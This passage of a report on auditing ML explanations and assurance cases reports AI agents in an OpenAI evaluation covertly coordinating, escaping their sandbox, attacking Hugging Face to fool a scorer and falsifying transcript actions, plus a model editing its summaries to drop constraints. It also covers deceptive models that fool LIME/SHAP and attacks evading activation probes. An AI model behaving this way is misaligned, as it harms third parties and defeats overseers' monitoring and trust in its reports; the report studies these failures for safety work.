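and the limit doubles to about 2%. Veterinary scientists face this problem when they try to show that a region is free of a cattle disease, because their tests miss some infected animals. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, give the probability of finding at least one case as

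1 − (1 − *p* × *s*)ⁿ

where *s* is the share of cases that the test catches. Setting this to 95% gives the following limits:

| Clean explanations | Limit if the method catches every bad reason | Limit if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | None |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The first row is a good argument against judging a model by one sensible explanation.

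The value of *s* depends on the method, the auditor and the fault. If the method shows 80% of bad reasons and the auditor recognises 60% of those it shows, *s* is 0.48. A method might catch 90% of visible tags but only 10% of blurred backgrounds. In that case, 300 clean explanations would give a limit of 1.1% for tags and 10% for backgrounds. If the method can't show a fault, *s* is zero for that fault and the calculation gives no limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking similar questions when a trial finds no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

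A limit for all patients may be far too low for some groups. A random sample of 300 would contain about six people with the rare lung condition. Six clean explanations give a limit of 39% for that group, even if the method catches everything. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 clean explanations from people with the condition. She could select those patients directly or draw about 15,000 patients at random to find that many.

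One bad explanation can be much more informative than one good one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of test messages correctly. The explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers then found "Posting" in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism.

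The explanation showed a bad reason, and the count showed that it could affect many predictions. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained after people had removed many of the misleading words was right 69.0% of the time on the websites, though it did worse on the original test. One explanation was therefore enough to cast doubt on a model with excellent test results, but even 300 explanations showing good reasons could not prove that a model never uses a bad one.

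### Contested cases and changing inputs

The calculation assumes that every prediction has the same chance of being in the sample. Contested predictions break this assumption because people contest mainly the outcomes they dislike. Suppose a bank's model makes 10,000 predictions, 100 of them for bad reasons. If applicants contest 40% of those and 2% of the rest, the bank will receive 238 complaints, of which 40 (17%) involve bad reasons, compared with 1% of all predictions.

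Examining only contested predictions can also make the model look better than it is. If the bad reason leads the model to approve loans it should refuse, hardly any applicant will complain. The bank could then examine 300 contested predictions and find nothing wrong. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from patients and doctors. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites official guidance against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

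Predictions that a monitor has flagged aren't a random sample either, because the monitor selects for what it was set to detect. They are still a good place to look for faults. For animal disease, Meletis and colleagues recommend testing the animals most likely to be infected, because this finds disease with fewer tests. But to estimate how common a fault is across all predictions from such a sample, an auditor has to know how much more likely the selected cases were to have it.

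The limit also applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the sample. Suppose the model uses a bad reason for every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of patients. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing nobody from that group. If the hospital then opens a specialist clinic and the group grows to 5% of patients, the model will use bad reasons for at least 5% of its predictions. The auditor's limit of 1% will be wrong, even though nobody has changed the model.

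Accuracy can change in the same way. If patients with the rare lung condition made up 10% of patients instead of 2%, the model's overall accuracy would fall from 95% to 91.3%. Methods for showing that a population is free of disease allow for the chance that an infection has arrived since the last tests. Similarly, an auditor would need a new sample after a change in the patients, equipment or model.

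### What averages hide

Many general explanations come from averaging specific ones, and opposite effects can then cancel. Suppose that gender has a score of +0.4 for half of the patients and −0.4 for the other half:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

Gender influences every prediction, but it would rank last. Averaging the absolute values of the scores would correct this by giving 0.4. However, it would not show which patients the feature helps or harms, and it would still mix up how large an effect is with how common it is. A feature that scores 0.4 for one patient in ten and zero for the rest has the same average, 0.04, as a feature that scores 0.04 for everybody.

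A model can use a feature even if that feature's SHAP score is zero for every patient. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove this in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* for the common version of SHAP, which replaces left-out features with values from other patients. As an example, the table gives an invented model's output for each combination of two blood pressure measures. Parentheses mark combinations that no patient has, and the other five are equally common.

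| | Mean pressure low | Mean pressure medium | Mean pressure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure low | 52% | 52% | (32%) |
| Systolic pressure medium | (10%) | 50% | (90%) |
| Systolic pressure high | (68%) | 48% | 48% |

For real patients, the output depends entirely on systolic pressure. But take a patient for whom both measures are low. The average output for all patients is 50%. If SHAP starts with his systolic pressure, it fills in mean pressures from other patients and gets

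0.2 × 52% + 0.6 × 52% + 0.2 × 32% = 48%

so systolic pressure seems to lower the output by 2 points. If SHAP starts with his mean pressure instead, it gets

0.4 × 52% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 68% = 50%

and adding his systolic pressure raises this to 52%, an increase of 2 points. The average of −2 and +2 is zero. The same happens for the other four kinds of patient, and mean pressure gets all the credit.

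Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the cases include combinations of values that no patient has. In the example, this raises the average size of the score for systolic pressure from zero to 3.2 points. The researchers prove that developers can safely drop a feature if its average is small after shuffling. A large average is harder to interpret because it may come entirely from these unreal combinations. Developers who want to use a low average as evidence that a model ignores ethnicity should at least shuffle the data first.

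### Selecting cases and keeping all of them

Developers can avoid averaging by using SP-LIME, the algorithm with which Ribeiro and colleagues choose a few explanations to show a reviewer. It first explains every case in a dataset with LIME and gives each feature *j* an overall importance:

*I*ⱼ = √(|*w*₁ⱼ| + |*w*₂ⱼ| + …)

Here *w*₁ⱼ is the feature's weight in the explanation of the first case, and so on. A word with a weight of 1 in each of 100 documents has an importance of 10, and a word with that weight in only one document has an importance of 1.

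SP-LIME then picks the case whose explanation contains the features with the greatest total importance. It keeps adding the case that contributes the most importance from features the reviewer hasn't yet seen, until it reaches the number of explanations she is willing to read. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In an illustration with five documents and five words, it picks two documents that together cover all but one of the words.

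Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection of messages with people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw explanations of up to six words for each of six messages, then had to choose the better of the two religion classifiers. With 100 people in each condition, those who saw SP-LIME's selection chose correctly more often than those who saw a random one.

SP-LIME is likely to leave out rare features. If a hospital's tag affects one patient in 200, more common features will usually take priority. The algorithm also ignores the signs of the weights and counts a feature as covered once it has appeared, so a reviewer might see that age raises one patient's predicted risk and never learn that it lowers another's. She also can't apply the 3/*n* rule to the selection, because it isn't random. She could read a random sample too, to estimate how common bad reasons are.

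Lundberg and colleagues keep the explanation of every case. They work with models built from decision trees, for which they found a fast way to calculate exact SHAP scores, so they can explain whole datasets. They combine the results in five ways:

- A summary plot has a dot for each person's score on each feature, so rare but large effects remain visible.
- A dependence plot compares the value of one feature with its score for each person.
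- Interaction scores separate a feature's own effect from its effect in combination with another. In the mortality model, the difference in risk between men and women was greatest at age 60.
- A monitoring plot follows how much each feature adds to the model's error over time.
- Clustering groups people whose predictions have similar explanations.

The monitoring plot can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the average error. The researchers simulated using a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for one of the rooms showed when it began. Another plot led them to a real fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

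These plots lose less information than an average or a small selection, but they cover only the people in the dataset. The interaction scores deal with pairs of features, so an effect that depends on three may be hard to see. Someone also has to notice the few unusual dots, which is hard with 79 features and harder with the 2,185 in the model of hospital procedures.

### When the developer wants a clean result

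Explanations can mislead an auditor because the method fails, but also because a developer intends them to. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a developer can build a biased model that gets innocent-looking explanations from both methods. Using data on criminal defendants, crime in different communities and loan applicants, they built models that based decisions about real cases entirely on race or gender. They report that the explanations still did not identify race or gender as important.

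In an audit based on sampled explanations, *s* could therefore be zero for the very fault the auditor is looking for. Three hundred clean explanations would then be no better than one. An auditor who can't rule out deception can't use a value of *s* measured on models that don't deceive. The finding does not suggest that ordinary developers build deceptive models.

An auditor might try to check the explanations against the model's other predictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied an auditor who has only a random sample of cases, with the company's prediction and explanation for each. Many explanations amount to a simple rule for cases similar to the one explained, so she can test the rule on the other sampled cases it covers. The amount of data she needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of cases each explanation covers. If an explanation covers one case in 10,000, she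 needs about 100,000 cases to find ten that test it.

The share of cases an explanation covers can be far smaller in data with many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which a linear explanation for certain cases must either be wrong at least one time in six or cover no more than 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases, where *d* is the number of features. With 25 features, that is about one case in 282 billion. Real data may be easier, and they accept that some explanations of simple tables can be checked in this way. Their analysis doesn't cover SHAP because its scores don't come with a rule for similar cases. They conclude that auditors of complex models need more access to the model.

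*XAudit* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about audits of simple models. It examines how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, and finds that explanations can reduce the number. Counterfactuals were especially helpful for linear classifiers, because the smallest change that flips a linear classifier's output, measured by Euclidean distance, is proportional to its weights. One such counterfactual, if the company reports it honestly, therefore shows whether a feature has any weight.

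When honesty is in doubt, the auditor should also look at the model's decisions. The models that Slack and colleagues built still discriminated in their predictions for real people, so comparing outcomes by race or gender would have revealed the discrimination without the use of explanations. In less extreme cases, a difference in outcomes might have a legitimate cause, and the auditor would need enough access to the model to investigate it.

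## How can explanations from operation update the case made before deployment?

An auditor who has read 300 clean explanations can rely on her limit of 1% only while the patients, the equipment and the model stay much the same. Traditional assurance cases have a similar weakness. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk at a meeting on software certification, describes them as static. Engineers establish enough confidence to approve a system, and if they have to change the argument once the system is in service, the argument was invalid to begin with. A weaning model could hardly meet that standard, because a hospital's patients, drugs and machines change all the time.

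### Assumptions that engineers keep testing

A *dynamic assurance case* is one that its writers expect to revise. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, with an example from aviation. Engineers identify the doubtful points in their argument, monitor data that bear on them, analyse what the data mean for the argument, and respond. For the weaning model, one doubtful point might be the assumption that the ward's ventilators report breathing volume the same way as those that supplied the training data. The engineers choose a measurement to check this assumption and set an acceptable range for it. If the measurement leaves that range, they lower their confidence in every claim that depends on the assumption and may restrict the model's use until they have new evidence.

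Asaadi, Denney and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, extended the approach to autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Later, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, worked out what to monitor by analysing the safety argument, which should stop engineers from monitoring only what is easy to record. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, connected the assurance case to the software operators already use to supervise a remote system.

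McDermid and colleagues suggest that specific explanations could supply some of the measurements. Explanations of critical predictions would then update both the assumptions in the case and the confidence placed in the system at approval. They suggest this in one sentence and do not test it. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since DeepLIFT took one or two minutes on a modest computer to rank the features for their weaning networks.

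Explanations are attractive as evidence because they are available before outcomes are. A hospital can see the scores behind each prediction immediately, but it may wait days to learn whether a patient managed without the ventilator. If the clinician rejected the model's advice, the hospital may never learn whether the advice was right.

### A ventilator that reads high

Suppose that the weaning model is a logistic regression that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of "ready" for every millilitre of breathing volume. At approval, patients averaged 450 ml. If the software treats the features as independent, the SHAP score for breathing volume is

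0.01 × (reading − 450)

so the scores averaged zero. The hospital then buys ventilators that report 60 ml more for the same breath.

| | Old ventilators | New ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 450 ml | 510 ml |
| Average score for breathing volume | 0 | +0.6 |
| Output for one borderline patient | 40% | 55% |

The extra 0.6 multiplies the odds of "ready" by about 1.8. If the hospital acts on any probability above 50%, the borderline patient is now "ready", although her breathing hasn't changed.

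The assurance case could include a check for this. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average over 100 patients has a standard error of 0.08. An alarm set at three standard errors, or 0.24 in either direction, would go off by chance in about one batch in 370. A shift of 0.6 would almost certainly set it off. If only half the beds had new ventilators, the average would shift by 0.3, and the alarm would go off in about three batches out of four.

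An alarm should change confidence by a definite amount. Say that engineers put the chance of an unnoticed equipment change in any month at 2%, and expect an alarm in 90% of months with such a change and 1% of other months (patients change too). After an alarm, the probability of an equipment change is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

so confidence in the assumption falls from 98% to 35%. After a month with no alarm it rises to 99.8%.

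The scores show that breathing volume accounts for the shift, but not why the recorded volumes changed. The hospital might be admitting patients who breathe more deeply. To find out, staff can compare the scores from old and new ventilators, or deliver the same measured breath through both. If the ventilators are the cause, the claim that the model's tested error rate applies on this ward no longer has support. The claim that breathing volume is a sound basis for the judgement still has support, because it rests on clinical evidence that the new ventilators don't affect.

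For a model this simple, tracking the average reading would have worked just as well. Tracking scores is more useful when a model has dozens of features, because it weights each shift by its effect on the output. A 60 ml shift in a feature the model barely uses would change that feature's score only slightly and raise no alarm.

This check can fail without anyone noticing. SHAP scores compare each patient with a reference group. If the software keeps replacing that group with recent patients, the reference average will also rise to 510 ml, the scores will average zero again, and the drift will disappear from the chart. The software should therefore keep using the reference group from the approval. The check also can't detect a change in what a reading means for the patient. If the hospital adopts a new sedative, the same alertness score might go with a different chance of breathing unaided,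 while the readings and SHAP scores look the same as before. The hospital could detect that change only from patients' outcomes, which Lundberg and colleagues use in their plots that divide a model's error among its features.

### Detecting an output with a new explanation

Detecting a drift in an average takes many predictions, so it can't flag a single bad output. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposal for checking one output at a time. Paul Christiano described it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) while at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. In the center's standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. In the trusted data, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. An unusual plan might produce the same picture by putting a photograph in front of the lens. The AI would correctly predict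 "diamond visible" in both cases, but for different reasons.

Researchers start with a set of cases that people trust and look for an explanation of the model's behavior on them in terms of its internal workings. When the model produces a new output, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If it doesn't, they flag the output for investigation.

For example, suppose a toy model outputs the larger of two internal signals, A and B. B is zero in every trusted case, so "the output equals A" explains them all. In a new case, A is 0.2 and B is 0.9. The model outputs 0.9, but the explanation predicts 0.2, so the case is anomalous. Detecting the anomaly doesn't require knowing in advance what B responds to or having seen an example of it, whereas a linear probe would have needed labelled examples.

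Deciding what counts as the same explanation is much harder in a real network. "The network multiplied the inputs by its weights" covers every possible output, so it would never raise an alarm. An explanation that lists the exact activity in each trusted case covers no new case, so it would raise one every time. A useful explanation has to fall between these two and leave out any mechanism that the trusted cases don't need, as B was left out above. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for a formal basis in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which describes *heuristic arguments*. These resemble proofs but give estimates that further considerations can overturn. They left open whether any procedure has all the properties they want.

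Even a perfect definition of the normal explanation would leave two problems. First, an X-ray of a rare lung condition might activate a sound part of the model that no trusted case had used, and the detector would flag it. Second, the method finds departures from what people approved, so it helps only if they approved the right thing. If the trusted X-rays include a hospital's tag that the model relies on, reliance on the tag is part of the normal explanation, and the detector will never flag it.

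Experiments have had to use rough substitutes for an explanation. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets in which measurements may look good either because the outcome is good or because something has interfered with them. Their detection methods did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets, but were far from perfect.

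EleutherAI, a research group, reported less encouraging results in its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* (2024). It used language models trained to make systematic errors when a certain name appeared in the prompt. Detectors that estimated how much each internal component had affected the output, which is closer to an explanation, did not consistently do better than detectors that only compared patterns of activity. Detectors also worked better on batches than on single cases, which is a drawback because the method's appeal is that it can judge a single case.

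Detectors that look only at activity may also be easy to evade. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) altered harmful prompts until a model's activity looked harmless. Against probes for harmful requests, the attacks could often reduce detection from 100% to zero while the model still complied 90% of the time. A detector based on a real explanation might be harder to fool, since something in the model would still have to cause the harmful output. But the experiments included no such detector, so for now mechanistic anomaly detection is a research aim that could not provide strong evidence in an assurance case.

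### Explaining the Hugging Face incident

When monitoring fails to prevent harm, people have to explain afterwards what happened. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day.

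Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks (the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way). The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by other means, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never implemented that check. In September, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI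 security* still described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, which is the more obvious explanation.

The agents' actions also support this conclusion, which matters because their written reasoning might leave out or invent motives. Within hours of setting up the board, and days before the attack, they had worked out how to generate the answers themselves, so stolen answers would have added little. They also put great effort into disguising how they had got their answers, which makes sense only if they expected someone or something to check.

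The distinction affects the remedy. Removing impossible tasks might have eliminated the motive METR describes, at least for the agents that started looking for a way to cheat, but guarding the answers more closely would not have. Other agents joined later, and their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their participation to a belief that the shared research would be useful and to a general inclination to help their peers.

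METR attaches several caveats:

- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. The analysis agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could have lied without the investigators noticing.
- The data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
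- At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had falsified. Those that METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

The investigators also could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. AISI changed Astra's instructions and counted how many attacks disappeared. METR could not run similar experiments on this model, such as giving it possible tasks or telling it truthfully how the scorer worked. METR's account of the motives therefore fits a large body of records but has not been tested with that kind of experiment.

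The agents' motive is also only part of the explanation. METR's remit did not include how they came to behave this way. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's August report found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, and that the models had been leaving messages since May. METR had earlier proposed that investigators try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the planned remedy would address the cause. The Decoder reports that this work could take weeks or months.

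### What OpenAI changed

The incident undermined OpenAI's assumption about where the risk was. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it had considered the highest-risk work. The attack came from an evaluation instead. Business Today reports that OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all evaluations of this kind. Staff halt the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

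OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of the incident. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one, because the developers already knew what had happened when they built the monitors, and a replay can't show how agents would behave if they knew about the new monitoring.

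In one case, explanations of failures in operation changed the evidence required before a model's next approval. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

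On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making such documentation a condition for continuing any major reinforcement-learning run. Safety cases usually concern deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still defines them that way. OpenAI's proposal would apply them during training, when the model is still changing and can already do damage.

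The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which combine an argument made in advance with checks during the training run. Before the run, developers would remove rewards for cheating from the training tasks and attack their own closed environments to find gaps. During the run, they would track how often the model recognises tests and stop at set thresholds. A live monitor would also alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers would also investigate incidents. A threshold works like the range in a dynamic assurance case, since crossing it means the argument for continuing no longer holds.

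In the September incident, monitors quickly caught a model reaching the internet, but the automatic stop failed. Tom's Hardware reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers ended it by hand. A safety case that supported "we will stop unsafe runs" only with the monitor's detection rate would have missed this failure, so detecting a problem and stopping it need separate evidence.

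OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if fully implemented. The guidelines cover only training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. It also said that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that monitoring now covers all internal use involving tools.

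Outsiders increasingly help explain incidents. By October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. But access is still voluntary, so the companies largely decide which records an investigator sees.

### Records for later explanation

An investigator can explain an old output only if somebody kept what she needs. The weaning example and the July incident suggest a minimum:

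| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, with the equipment that produced it | Nobody can tell a deep breath from a ventilator that reads high |
| The model version, in a form that people can run again | Investigators cannot test a suspected cause |
| The explanation as the user saw it, with its settings and reference data | Recalculation may give different scores from those she relied on |
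| The full transcript, with the time of each action | Investigators have to reconstruct the order of events |
| What the user did, and the outcome | Nobody can tell whether the explanation helped |

METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because its transcripts recorded only when each run started and ended. Summaries are a poor substitute for transcripts. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

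OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing a transcript later. That would not have helped with the falsified actions in July, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. Developers also need a second record of what the computers did, made by equipment that the agent cannot reach. The chains of thought may have been more reliable in this case, since METR found that the agents showed little tendency to manipulate them.

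### After an update

When developers retrain a model, its old explanations still describe the old version. Suppose version 1 scored a patient's record 0.55, "ready" to have her breathing tube removed, and version 2 scores the same record 0.45, "not ready". If she later asks why staff removed the tube, an explanation of version 2's output won't answer her, because staff acted on version 1's. The hospital must therefore keep version 1, or at least the explanation it produced at the time.

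Approval of version 2 needs new explanations, even if its accuracy and most of its predictions are the same. As the proof about overlapping features showed, two equally accurate models can rely on different measures of blood pressure, so a reviewer can't assume that the old ranking still applies. Monitoring tools also need to be checked again, because the activations that a linear probe reads may represent something else after retraining. The probe will still produce a score, but a reviewer won't be able to tell from the score that it measures something different. The trusted explanation in mechanistic anomaly detection and the alarm range for the breathing-volume scores have the same problem.

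If the assurance case states which evidence supports each claim, engineers can keep the clinical evidence that lactate is a sound basis for weaning and redo only the rankings, faithfulness tests and error rates. They should also compare both versions on a fixed set of patients. Any change in the scores must then come from the model or the explanation method, because the patients and ventilators are the same.

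## What do regulators and courts require at each stage?

Engineers mostly choose which explanations to put in an assurance case. But in some fields they also have to satisfy a regulator, and people affected by a model's predictions may have a legal right to an explanation. European aviation guidance sets separate objectives for explanations that support approval or investigation and for explanations that help people use a system. Data protection and credit law focus instead on the person who receives a decision.

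### Two kinds of explainability in aviation

In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (Level 2). The paper gives manufacturers early notice of what EASA expects to require. It is not law, but the agency can already refer to it in individual certification projects.

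| | Development and post-ops explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the guidance | AI assurance | Human factors |
| Audience | Engineers, certification authorities, accident investigators | Flight crew, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers |
| What needs explaining | The whole model or one output | Outputs that matter to the user's task |
| Aim | Clarify how inputs lead to outputs, detect remaining bias, rule out unintended behaviour | Help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |

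"Post-ops" means after operation, so EASA puts accident investigators in the same group as engineers, although the investigators start work after the flight. EASA seems to group people more by how deeply they need to understand the system than by when. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), which describes a tool for planning routes, splits EASA's categories further into developers, end users, and the people responsible for governance and maintenance.

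EASA sets nine objectives for development and post-ops explainability. The manufacturer should identify who needs explanations and why, then choose methods that explain the whole model, single outputs, or both. For image networks, EASA mentions saliency maps, among other methods, only as examples. The system should also indicate the level of confidence in each output, check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was built for, and record the results.

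Learning assurance covers the evidence from data, training and testing. EASA calls it a "prerequisite" and considers explainability impractical without it. Explanations add to that evidence, but EASA does not expect them to create confidence in a model by themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues also put validation first for medical models, but they doubt that explanations of single predictions help clinicians at all.

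To meet the recording objective for accident investigation, EASA expects a system on board an aircraft to have a memory unit that can survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and find out when communication between the system and the crew got worse. This may require voice recordings or images of what people did at their workstations. METR did not have such a complete record of the Hugging Face incident.

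Official accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to decide who was responsible. The records are therefore more useful for building confidence and making improvements than for supporting anyone's right to contest a decision. A manufacturer can use the same kind of data to check whether inputs have drifted since approval.

Under EASA's scheme, operational explanations should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. How much explanation the user needs depends on the system. A display that improves detection of nearby aircraft needs no new kind of explanation, but an assistant that suggests where to divert a flight does, because the pilot has to judge the suggestion.

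EASA illustrates the timing of explanations with a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The crew should know before the system does this, because it affects how the aircraft performs and could startle them. In an emergency, a full explanation may have to wait until afterwards. Pilots can also use general explanations from their training to interpret the system's behaviour during a flight, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

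The definition of relevance requires that a person can use the explanation to assess whether the decision is appropriate. This is a better standard than whether the explanation makes her trust the system more. EASA suggests including the sources behind a decision, and notes that two pilots need to use the same weather data. If a diversion assistant named its weather source, the pilots could check it quickly.

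EASA's advice on how detailed explanations should be is less convincing. It suggests that a user who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while a distrustful user may want more detail. But the pilot who trusts the system most is also the most likely to accept a wrong output. If manufacturers follow this advice, she may get the least information to help her notice the error.

Validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness. Manufacturers should ensure that each explanation is valid, but EASA describes possible means of compliance only for the other four attributes. A manufacturer could therefore have detailed evidence that pilots understand an explanation but very little evidence that the explanation describes what the model computed. Erasure tests would be one way to provide the missing evidence.

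### What is changing in aviation

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for turning this framework into rules. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone regulation blog 120magl, reports that the proposal includes operational explainability under human-centred design, covers Levels 1 and 2, and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

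In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that explainability and human-centred design help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. It also says that certified systems may not learn in operation, so developers would have to retrain them offline and introduce each update through a controlled process. Besides helping with safety, this restriction means that a general explanation from the time of approval still describes the model until the next update.

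The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. EASA (2026) is more flexible. It told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context, and that a software tool may not need separate qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. That position fits the evidence that explanations help most when they make an answer easy to check, since people can sometimes check an answer independently without an explanation.

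Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, dated 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 systems, which operate with little or no human intervention, and other techniques, including reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the proposed issue still separates operational explanations from the deeper ones for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators.

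Level 3 makes that division more important. Issue 02 observed that a fully autonomous system has no end user and so needs no operational explanation. Proposed Issue 03 suggests that a separate oversight system could, in some cases, take over from the human who watches the system. In those cases nobody would be there to notice a strange explanation, so confidence would depend much more on evidence from before deployment and on monitoring.

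Neither document was binding as of September 2026. That month, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) accepted comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August.

### Process and outcome in UK guidance

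EASA's lists of people who need explanations do not include passengers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, pays much more attention to people affected by a decision. Its guidance, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes *process-based* explanations, which show that an organisation designed and used a system responsibly, from *outcome-based* explanations, which make clear what happened in a particular decision.

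Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. A process-based explanation might describe how the bank checked its training data and who is accountable for the model. An outcome-based explanation would give the reasons for this refusal in everyday language. If an employee made the final decision with help from a model, the bank should also explain how the employee reached that decision.

The ICO applies the distinction to six types of explanation. Four of them might cover the following for the refused applicant:

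| Type | Process-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the bank chose a model it could explain | Which factors led to this result, and how they apply to her |
| Data | How the bank collected and checked its training data | Which data about her the model used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the bank did to prevent bias | Whether it treated her like similar applicants |
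| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each stage | How she can ask a person to review the decision |

The other two types cover safety and performance, and the effects on individuals and society.

Process-based explanations differ from general explanations of a model. A bank could describe its staff training, data checks and complaints procedure in detail without saying which features its model relies on. An auditor would learn little from this about whether the model relied heavily on postcodes, but she might learn whether anyone at the bank had checked.

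The ICO wants data explanations to reassure people about how an organisation built its system and to let them object if the system used incorrect information. Someone who accepts the reasons for a refusal can instead act on them, changing her behaviour to get a better result next time.

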